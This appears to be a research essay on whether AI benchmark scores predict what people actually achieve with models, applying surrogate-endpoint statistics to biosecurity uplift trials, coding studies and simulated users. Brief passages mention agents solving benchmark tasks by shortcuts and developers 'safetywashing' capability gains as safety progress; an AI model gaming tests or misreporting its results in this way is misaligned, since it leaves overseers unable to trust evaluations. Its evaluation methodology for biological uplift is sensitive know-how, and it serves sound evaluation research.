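In the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate affects the outcome rather than merely correlating with it.

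To apply this to AI, let the treatment be access to a model, or to a newer model instead of an older one. The surrogate is a test score, and the outcome is what people achieve. In the simplest case:

change in outcome = (change in score × outcome gained per point) + direct effect

The direct effect is the part of the treatment's effect on the outcome that the score doesn't capture. Suppose a newer model scores 20 points higher on a benchmark, and each point adds 0.5 percentage points to the share of people who complete a task. The better score alone would raise success by 10 percentage points. But the newer model also sounds more confident, so people trust it more and overlook its mistakes, which lowers success by 12 percentage points. Success therefore changes by 20 × 0.5 − 12 = −2 percentage points, for example from 40% to 38%. Score and success still correlate, because among models that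 people trust equally, those with higher scores help more.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a developer who wants to rule out uplift. Suppose another new model scores 4 points lower than the old one but explains each step more clearly, which adds 12 points to success. Success rises by −4 × 0.5 + 12 = 10 points, but judging by the scores alone, the new model would seem slightly safer.

A direct effect is only one cause of the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk:

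1. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? Over-trust is an example.
2. Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Skilled participants may ask a model better questions, get better answers and also finish more tasks. Good answers would then predict success even if they helped nobody.
3. Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome only in others?

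As an example of the third possibility, suppose 80 of 100 participants are experienced and would do equally well with an old or a new model. The other 20 are beginners, whose success rate rises by 0.5 percentage points for each point of answer quality. The new model's answers are 10 points better for the experienced people but 10 points worse for the beginners. Average answer quality rises by 6 points, while the overall success rate falls by 1 percentage point.

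*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For a comparison of two models, the conditions are that (1) higher test scores go with better human results, (2) the new model does at least as well as the old one on the test across the whole range of scores, and (3) people do at least as well with the new model as with the old one when the scores are equal. Over-trust breaks the third condition. Testers can check the second without human participants, but they need human results for the other two.

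These conditions concern averages, which may not be what matters for misuse. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work on an individual version of the paradox, in which a good surrogate result hides harm to some people. A model could similarly make most users slightly worse at a task while helping a few a great deal, and those few might include an attacker.

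### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate. His definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), requires that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria. Below, P(Y | S) means the distribution of outcomes among people with a given value of the surrogate.

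1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The last criterion amounts to requiring a direct effect of zero. The over-trust example fails it because its direct effect is −12 points.

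Researchers can rarely establish that an effect is exactly zero. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* (Callegaro and Tibaldi, 2019) explains that in practice they accept the fourth criterion if the surrogate has a statistically significant effect and the treatment has no significant effect once the surrogate is accounted for. Researchers can therefore accept a bad surrogate because their trial has too few people to detect the treatment's direct effect.

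A good surrogate can also fail a statistical test because the analysis assumes the wrong relationship between surrogate and outcome. Callegaro and Tibaldi simulated trials of a vaccine that was about 96% effective and worked entirely through the surrogate. Under the usual analysis, which assumes a straight-line relationship, 34% of the simulated trials wrongly showed a direct effect, meaning one that bypasses the surrogate. That fell to 4% when the analysis allowed a curve.

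The second criterion creates a different problem for uplift trials because it requires a significant effect on the final outcome (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015, *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*). Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core laboratory tasks, so their trial could not validate any surrogate for that outcome under this criterion, however good the surrogate was.

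Unmeasured differences between people are another difficulty, because they can make the surrogate and the outcome rise together. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but have not produced convincing claims that a surrogate is valid.

### A benchmark scores the model, not the participant

In a drug trial, each patient has both a blood pressure and a survival time, so researchers can compare survival between treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Benchmark scores do not allow this comparison. In Hong and colleagues' trial, everyone with AI had access to the same models, and the people without AI had no model to score. The score therefore only identifies which group someone was in, so researchers cannot check whether AI access affects the outcome among people with equal scores.

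Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about commercial AI products. A company scores a model's answers but wants to know what its customers do, and it cannot observe both on the same unit.

Researchers can partly fix this by measuring something about each participant, such as how accurate the model's answers to that person were. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly checked which participants had used the right materials. With such a measurement, researchers can apply all four criteria, but they need a human trial to get it, so it cannot replace the trial.

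A benchmark also omits what people do with an answer. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a health trial in which models working alone identified 95% of medical conditions, while people using the models identified 34%. Raman and colleagues divided the fall of 61 points into three parts:

| Change from the benchmark | Accuracy afterwards | Fall |
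|---|---|---|
| Patients write the questions instead of doctors | 83% | 12 points |
| The model and the patient have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Real people make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

Better benchmarks could reproduce the first two changes, which account for about half the fall. The last 30 points depend on human decisions, which a benchmark cannot measure. This split is approximate because the 30 points are a remainder, so they include anything the first two steps missed.

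### Trial-level surrogacy

A more practical approach is to compare effects across trials instead of comparing people within one trial. Each trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If one reliably predicts the other across many trials, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy. Researchers estimate it with a line:

bᵢ = c + d × aᵢ + error

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in trial i. The line's R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in b that the line explains. An R² of 1 means effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome perfectly, and an R² of 0 means they do not help at all.

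Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer: whether any cancer remains in the tissue that surgeons remove after drug treatment, and how long patients survive without the cancer returning.

| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Patients | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery | Time without the cancer progressing or returning, or death | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
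| Survival without recurrence | Survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients with no cancer left at surgery did much better than the others, with less than half the risk at any given time (hazard ratio 0.44). Doctors can use this to judge an individual patient's prospects. But drugs that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably improve later outcomes, so clearance at surgery was of little use as a surrogate for judging new drugs. Survival without recurrence was far better for judging them. Using it can save years because, in this type of cancer, about 20% of patients have had a recurrence or died after six years, while it takes about 13 years for 20% to die.

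Doctors' reactions to a surrogate can weaken its link with the outcome. If some cancer remains after the first drug, a doctor may treat the patient more aggressively, which can reduce the difference in outcomes between a better and a worse first drug. Similarly, if AI developers put stronger safeguards on models that score high on a benchmark, people might achieve less with those models than with weaker ones. The benchmark would then look like a poor predictor even if it measured ability well.

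Trial-level surrogacy suits AI better than Prentice's criteria because it does not require a benchmark score for each participant. A trial that compares an older and a newer model gives both the difference in their benchmark scores and the difference in what people achieved with them. Vaccaro and colleagues' regression of uplift on benchmark scores uses the same idea.

Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can meet Prentice's fourth criterion within every trial while effects on it predict nothing across trials, and that the reverse can also happen. The proof also applies to a common defense of AI tests, that an automated grader agrees with human graders. Such agreement is useful, but it does not establish that a change in the score predicts a change in what users do.

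Schultzberg illustrated the method with 183 headline comparisons that the news site Upworthy had run on real readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. R² was 0.023. The rule for trusting the ratings without a test on readers required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline could qualify. This is not strong evidence against ratings by language models, because an informative headline may give readers less reason to click. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) tried simulated readers on data from the same site, and their raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on humans.

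### How the estimates can mislead

Measurement error makes a good surrogate look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, the true R² is 0.6, but random error in the scores and in the human results reduces the apparent R² to 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are.

Rare outcomes can also make a good surrogate look weak. Callegaro and Tibaldi simulated vaccine trials in which the true R² was 0.9 and the vaccine prevented about 90% of cases. Some groups of vaccinated people had no cases at all, which made the estimated effect in those groups almost infinite. The standard method estimated R² at 0.46 on average, and a method that limits extreme estimates gave about 0.72. Uplift trials have the same problem when almost nobody completes the task, so a few trials like Hong and colleagues' could make a good benchmark look useless.

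Pooling different kinds of trials can make a surrogate look better than it is. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of product change, in which the R² is 0 within each kind but 0.81 when the two are combined. The same could happen if cyber trials generally produced large gains in both scores and success while biology trials produced small gains in both. A line through all the trials would fit well, even though the scores could not predict which model helped people more in biology.

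An automated grader can reverse the result of a comparison if its error rate differs between the two models. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a new version of a product answers 2 percentage points more questions correctly than the old one. The grader marks 87% of the new version's correct answers as correct, compared with 90% of the old version's, so the new version appears 0.25 points worse. Adding more questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

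Even a fairly strong relationship between a surrogate and the outcome may leave most decisions uncertain. Statisticians calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that justifies predicting an improvement in the outcome. In Schultzberg's main example, with an R² of 0.6, a company that accepts a 10% risk of error could approve a change if the score rose by at least 2.94 points and reject it if the score fell by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would fall between these limits and need a test with people. A safety rule would instead have to limit the chance that a model gives more uplift than the developer will accept.

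### Correlates of protection

Vaccine research has some of the most useful surrogates. To find out directly whether a vaccine works, researchers may have to follow thousands of people until enough of them fall ill. Measuring antibodies takes much less time and fewer people. For hepatitis B, doctors generally treat an antibody level of at least 10 milli-international units per millilitre, measured soon after vaccination, as a sign of protection.

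Callegaro and Tibaldi distinguish two kinds of immune measurement. A correlate of risk is associated with the rate of infection. A correlate of protection must also predict a vaccine's efficacy from the difference in that measurement between vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. If people with high antibody levels fall ill less often only because they are healthier in general, antibodies are a correlate of risk but not of protection.

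These surrogates work better than extra heartbeats did partly because antibodies often help cause protection. They can block an infection, so a vaccine that produces more of them could plausibly prevent more disease. Researchers have also compared antibody levels with infections, and they limit how far they generalize the results. They call a correlate "specific" if it predicts protection in the setting of one trial, and "general" only if it does so across different populations and settings.

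SecureBio's correlates of uplift are closer to correlates of risk, because researchers have not yet shown that models that do better on them also help more people. Even if researchers showed this with novices, the correlates might not predict uplift in other settings.

### The similarity test for stand-in tasks

A human trial that uses a harmless task raises the same problem, because the result on the stand-in task has to predict the result on the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this with a measure of how similar the tasks are:

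1. Experts rate both tasks on 18 features, such as complexity, the knowledge required and whether the results can be reversed.
2. A formula combines the ratings into a similarity score, s.
3. A curve converts s into the probability that the stand-in is valid, meaning that uplift on one task has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the other.

The curve in their worked example is:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59s))

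| Similarity, s | Probability that the stand-in is valid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.78 (their example) | 88% |
| 1 | 91% |

Two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of passing, so the similarity of the tasks accounts for little of the 88% in the example. The 88% is therefore not evidence that the surrogate works. Vaccaro and colleagues chose these numbers only as an illustration and would estimate the real ones from data.

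The standard for passing is also low. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variance in uplift on the harmful task (0.25²), and knowing the stand-in result would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 3%. The same paper's main text suggests a much stricter standard, an R² above 0.25, which requires a correlation above 0.5.

The similarity score depends on how much weight each feature receives, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not state the weights behind their score of 0.78. If all 18 features have equal weights that add up to 1, the formula gives 1.08 for the same pair of tasks. Doubling every weight halves the score to 0.54, even though the tasks and the relative importance of their features have not changed. Researchers would need a formula with a fixed scale to compare scores from different studies.

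Collecting the data would be harder still. To estimate how uplift on one task correlates with uplift on another, researchers would have to measure both with several models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.25 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.76. Researchers could not measure uplift on the most harmful tasks, so they would have to assume that a pattern found among harmless tasks also holds for those.

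The ratings would still be useful without the probability, because researchers would have to list how the tasks differ. Readers could then consider whether any of those differences would change how much AI helps.

### A checklist for using a surrogate in place of a human trial

A developer who wants to rely on a score instead of running a human trial should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does the score measure something that causes the outcome? Records from human trials should show that people fail where the model's advice is poor and do better when it improves. The developer should also look for effects that the score misses, such as over-trust or clearer explanations.

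2. Have differences in the score predicted differences in what people achieve, across several models? One trial cannot show this, and neither can agreement between the test and another surrogate. The developer should report the uncertainty in R² as well as the estimate, and should not combine different kinds of task merely to get more data.

3. Do the earlier trials cover the same people and the same use? *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's results too far, from high-risk patients after a heart attack to people with many other heart conditions. A trial with novices likewise supports few conclusions about experts.

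4. Does anyone benefit from changing the score? A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, which may raise the score without changing what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Scores are more trustworthy if an outside group keeps the questions private and the developer is not rewarded for a particular result.

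5. Has anyone checked the relationship recently? In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of ten trials found an R² of 0.98 between effects on the time before the disease progressed and effects on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46, and Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression had weakened the link. To catch such changes, Schultzberg recommends choosing at random some of the cases that the score has apparently settled and testing them with people anyway.

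## Whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve with AI

Researchers have rarely tested this directly by comparing, in one human trial, what people achieve with models whose benchmark scores differ. Most trials cover a single model or let participants choose among several, so they can show whether high scores go together with large uplift, but not how much uplift increases with each extra point. In biology, people have so far gained most from AI on tasks that closely resemble benchmarks, while any gain in the laboratory was too small to detect reliably. Results in software vary widely.

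### Biology tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on existing benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between AI access and internet access only. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without AI. People with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

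One of the question sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions are about why practical virology work has gone wrong. Experts answered about 22% correctly, and OpenAI's o3 about 44%. One of the coding sets came from *ABC-Bench* (2026), on which leading models match or exceed experts.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | U |
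|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The U of 5.4 on the virology test is large partly because the comparison group knew almost nothing. A person must pick out every true statement to score on a question. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time, which is not far below the comparison group's score of 5.1%. The gain of 22.6 percentage points is easier to interpret. The novices would have gained about 39 points by copying o3's answers, so they achieved a little under 60% of that possible gain.

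AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave participants the published paper the task was based on, which left little for the models to add. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding information rather than understanding it. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

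Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. But extra time alone cannot explain the novices' scores, because novices without AI did far worse.

Models' own scores poorly predicted which tests people would do well on with AI. Models alone did more than twice as well on the molecular biology test as on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices with AI did slightly worse on the molecular biology test than on the exam. This compares different tests, not different models, so a better model might still help people more on the same test.

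People with AI also remained overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for people without AI. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong answer may waste weeks of work rather than lose one mark.

The main weakness of these results is that all the scores on the six question sets came from only ten people. They answered many questions, but a different ten might have used the models better or worse. A few of them also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. The researchers could not rule out that people in the comparison condition used AI on other websites.

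Testers' scoring rules can also change a model's score. *ABC-Bench* leaves out tasks that a model refused to do, while Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on Long-Form Virology. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and completes 45 of the rest, it scores 75% if testers leave out refusals and 45% if they count them as failures. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so a score that leaves out refusals would probably better predict what such users can achieve.

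### Plans graded by experts

Planning trials are a step closer to real work, because participants must combine many pieces of information. An early example was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks about biological threats, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with only the internet. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, and a RAND study from the same year also found no significant difference.

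Anthropic has since run a series of smaller trials with much stronger models.

| Model | Participants | U |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Novices | 2.1, later 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 people, no comparison group | Not measured |

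Anthropic changed both the participants and the tasks between trials, which may be why the table seems to show newer models helping less even as their benchmark scores rose. U also has a ceiling when graders use a scale with a maximum. In the Mythos Preview trial, people without AI scored 0.37 out of 1 and people with it scored 0.64. Perfect plans would have given a U of only 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.37).

A fairer comparison is the rise from 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic measured on the same task. We would expect such a rise if better models give more uplift. But each group had so few people that two or three unusually good or bad plans could produce a gap of that size.

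A higher grade does not necessarily mean that anyone has produced a workable plan. In the Mythos Preview trial, graders judged none of the plans fully workable, not even the best. U was 1.7 when calculated from grades, but it would be undefined if calculated from the number of fully workable plans, because neither group produced any.

Outsiders also have trouble checking these results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, and warns that trials like Anthropic's are less valuable if other researchers cannot examine the methods.

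### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave their 153 participants a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and no instructions. Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. Three of the five tasks formed the "core": keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table combines the main result with the rates for each task, which the research nonprofit that ran the trial gives in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

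| Task | Internet only | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The closest to significance was the difference in keeping cells alive (P = 0.059), a task that people with AI also finished about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference on this task was significant (80% against 62.5%). That result should be treated with caution because people who drop out may differ between the groups, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. With five independent tests and no real effect, there is a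 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17. These counts are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent. Someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group that starts better will usually stay ahead for several steps. The result is therefore better evidence that AI helped people start the tasks than that it helped them finish.

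The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, assuming that AI has a broadly similar effect on each. The model gave a U of 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Participants in this trial and in Zhang and colleagues' trial used many of the same models, including o3. Novices got more than five times as many virology questions right with AI, but on a typical laboratory task AI raised their success rate by perhaps 40%, if at all. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so comparing them does not isolate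 the effect of physical work. The ten-person Los Alamos pilot is too small to settle the question. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

### How much uplift the laboratory trial could detect

When success is rare, researchers need many people to detect even a large relative change. For two equal groups, the number of people per group is roughly:

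n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | People per group (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 137 |
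| 10% | 20% | 2 | 196 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 78 |

Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77 people, which were large enough to detect the effect they expected, a rise in success on the core tasks from about 19% to 40% with AI. At the lower success rates they saw, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% would have required about 137 people per group, or about 108 with the one-sided test they used, which can detect only improvement. They calculated that they had a 73% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, but only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%.

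A trial with low power may miss a real effect, but its data can still be informative. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and the interval for U runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results therefore count against a tripling of success on the core tasks, but they do not exclude a doubling, which would be a gain of 6.6 points.

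The trial provides some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of tripling novices' success, but it does not rule out a doubling, so how reassuring it is depends on how large an increase a developer would act on. Only nine people in total completed the core tasks, so a few chance outcomes could change the result substantially. If two more people with AI had finished, U would have been 1.2 instead of 0.79.

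### Software

METR's human trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is closer to ordinary work than any of the biology trials. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Measured as speed with AI divided by speed without it, U was 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. Models were already doing well on coding benchmarks at the time.

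METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A trial can only measure uplift on tasks people are willing to do with or without AI, and such tasks become rarer as AI becomes a normal tool.

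Scores matched what people achieved much more closely in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and reproduce its results. The best agent scored 100% on the researchers' corrected version, and several others scored 97.4%. The researchers then ran a small randomized experiment in which people reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an agent's help. People finished about twice as fast with an agent.

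The true speed-up may be larger, because every session with an agent finished within the three-hour limit but one in five sessions without an agent did not. Suppose that without AI, four people each take two hours and a fifth person would need six hours but has to stop after three. The recorded average is 2.2 hours, but without the limit it would have been 2.8.

CORE-Bench probably predicted a benefit better than other coding benchmarks did in METR's first trial because people in the CORE-Bench experiment did almost the same job as the agents. They reran unfamiliar code and could tell whether the results matched. METR's programmers worked on projects they knew well, so they had less to gain from AI, and their changes had to meet standards that an automatic test may not check. METR's trial also used models that were about a year older. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

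Even CORE-Bench is little help in choosing between the best agents, because their scores are nearly the same. The software around a model can matter more than the model. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one agent program and 51.3% in another. A developer who wants to predict uplift from a score needs to test the model in the tools people will use.

### Why people achieve less than the scores suggest

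The most obvious explanation, that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill, only partly fits the results for individual tasks. In its favor, both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to see techniques demonstrated. But Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the comparison group managed it. People with AI did better still. AI gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, where participants had to make several correct choices on a screen before starting any lab work.

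Hands-on skill may matter less if machines do more of the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* describes a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. Benchmark scores might therefore predict results better in an automated laboratory than they do for a novice working by hand.

Another possibility is that people used the models badly. The usual evidence for this, that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, is weaker than it looks. The count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the records from Claude did not include files, so some of these people may have sent images to Claude. People who uploaded more images were also no more likely to keep cells alive. Images may still help, since people may upload more of them when their work is going badly.

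Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence that people use models poorly, because participants could have copied a model's answer and often would have scored higher. Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' output, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Better training might therefore raise test scores. In a laboratory, however, deferring more could backfire when the model is wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell when it is. The model's stated confidence may not help, since Nadgir and colleagues found that agents' reported confidence was no better than guessing at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

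The tasks may also have been too hard for both groups. This would explain why Hong and colleagues could not detect a moderate effect, but not why so few people with AI succeeded. The researchers had planned for about 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 5% did. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had also overestimated how many would succeed. If the models had given novices anything like the practical ability of the virologists whom the models outscored, many more novices should have finished in eight weeks, even if the comparison group had still failed.

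AI use in the comparison group is the least convincing explanation. Four of its 76 members said they had used AI tools, in at most a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. If AI had been responsible for one of the comparison group's five successes, U would rise only from 0.79 to about 1. The count of four users comes from a survey, so the true number could be higher, but unreported use could hide a large effect only if it was common among the few members who succeeded.

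Finally, the benchmarks may test the wrong thing. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details to include. Benchmarks also test one answer at a time, while an eight-week project requires a long series of good decisions. Suppose a task requires ten decisions and a model gives good advice on 90% of decisions. If one bad decision ruins the task and the errors are independent, someone who follows all the advice will succeed about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

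DNA assembly is the clearest example of a benchmark failing to predict performance on its own subject. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on a benchmark about this kind of work, but in the trial the same models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the comparison group, but they were no more likely to have asked for the right ones. This happened before hands-on skill could affect the results.

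Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files. They noticed many of these problems only once agents had become good enough to run into them. Developers also sometimes alter benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI, which replaced the multiple-choice format of a laboratory benchmark with open questions. The change made the test more realistic, but scores on the two versions are not comparable, so mixing them would make a prediction of uplift inaccurate.

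The evidence points most strongly to bad advice on particular decisions, which novices had difficulty noticing. The tasks were also hard, which made any moderate benefit difficult to detect. Hands-on skill probably matters too, but nobody has measured it separately from the choices that come before it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations by changing one feature of a trial at a time.

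| Explanation | What to change or record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Have trained technicians carry out the novices' plans | Technicians succeed with plans that novices could not carry out |
| Poor use of AI | Give a random half of the AI group much more training | The trained half does clearly better |
| Tasks too hard | Use easier tasks or allow more time | A difference appears once more people can finish |
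| AI use by the comparison group | Monitor AI use during and outside sessions | The gap widens when monitoring is strict |
| Wrong benchmark questions | Give the models the decisions that participants faced | Models fail these despite high benchmark scores |

It would be especially informative to have the technicians also carry out plans from the comparison group. Suppose 5% of novices succeed in both groups, but technicians succeed with 40% of the plans made with AI and 10% of the plans made without it. The models' advice would then be useful, but novices would lack the hands-on skill to benefit from it. If technicians succeeded with 10% of both sets of plans, more hands-on skill would not be enough to make the advice useful.

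The last test in the table needs no new participants. Researchers could take problems from the chat records and give each one to the models twice, once in the novice's words and once in an expert's. If the models answered only the expert's version correctly, that would suggest the novices had used them poorly. If they got both versions wrong, that would show they lacked an ability the benchmark had seemed to confirm. Researchers would ideally run this test while the models from the trial are still available.

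None of these tests would show whether a higher-scoring model gives more uplift. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an older or a newer model in the same trial, which takes more people than comparing AI with no AI. If 20% of people succeed without AI, 30% with the older model and 40% with the newer one, researchers need about 78 people per group to distinguish the newer model from no AI, but about 353 per group to distinguish the two models. They could reduce that number by scoring progress through each task instead of only final success, provided that early progress predicts who finishes.

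## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A human trial may need hundreds of people per group to tell two models apart, so many testers use simulated users instead. Direct comparisons suggest that simulated users can often rank models or messages roughly as people would. They are much less reliable at predicting how large the differences are, how often people fail, and what a particular person will do.

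### How a simulated user works

In a typical test, a program passes messages between the simulated user, which has written instructions describing a person and a goal, and the system under test:

1. The simulated user reads its instructions and writes an opening message.
2. The system under test replies. It sees the conversation but not the simulated user's instructions.
3. The simulated user reads the conversation so far and writes its next message.
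4. The two continue until the simulated user reaches its goal or a limit on the number of turns.
5. An automated grader scores the transcript, or the simulated user gives a final answer or rating.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulator and settings for every system it tests, so that the results are comparable. It tried six language models in the role of user, chose Claude Sonnet 5, and limited each conversation to six turns. A model also checked whether repeated conversations covered each scenario's objectives, but a simulated user could pass that check without behaving much like a person.

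Simulated users can also judge conversations that real people had. In tests without a conversation, they can answer a survey or respond to an experimental scenario as a participant would.

### Answering questions with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models alone, real people and simulated users on the same 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, but the gap shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models.

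The researchers then built a simulated user by telling GPT-4o that it was a person trying to answer a question with an AI system's help. At each turn, it either wrote another message or gave its final answer. They also trained a version on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested both versions on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on individual questions.

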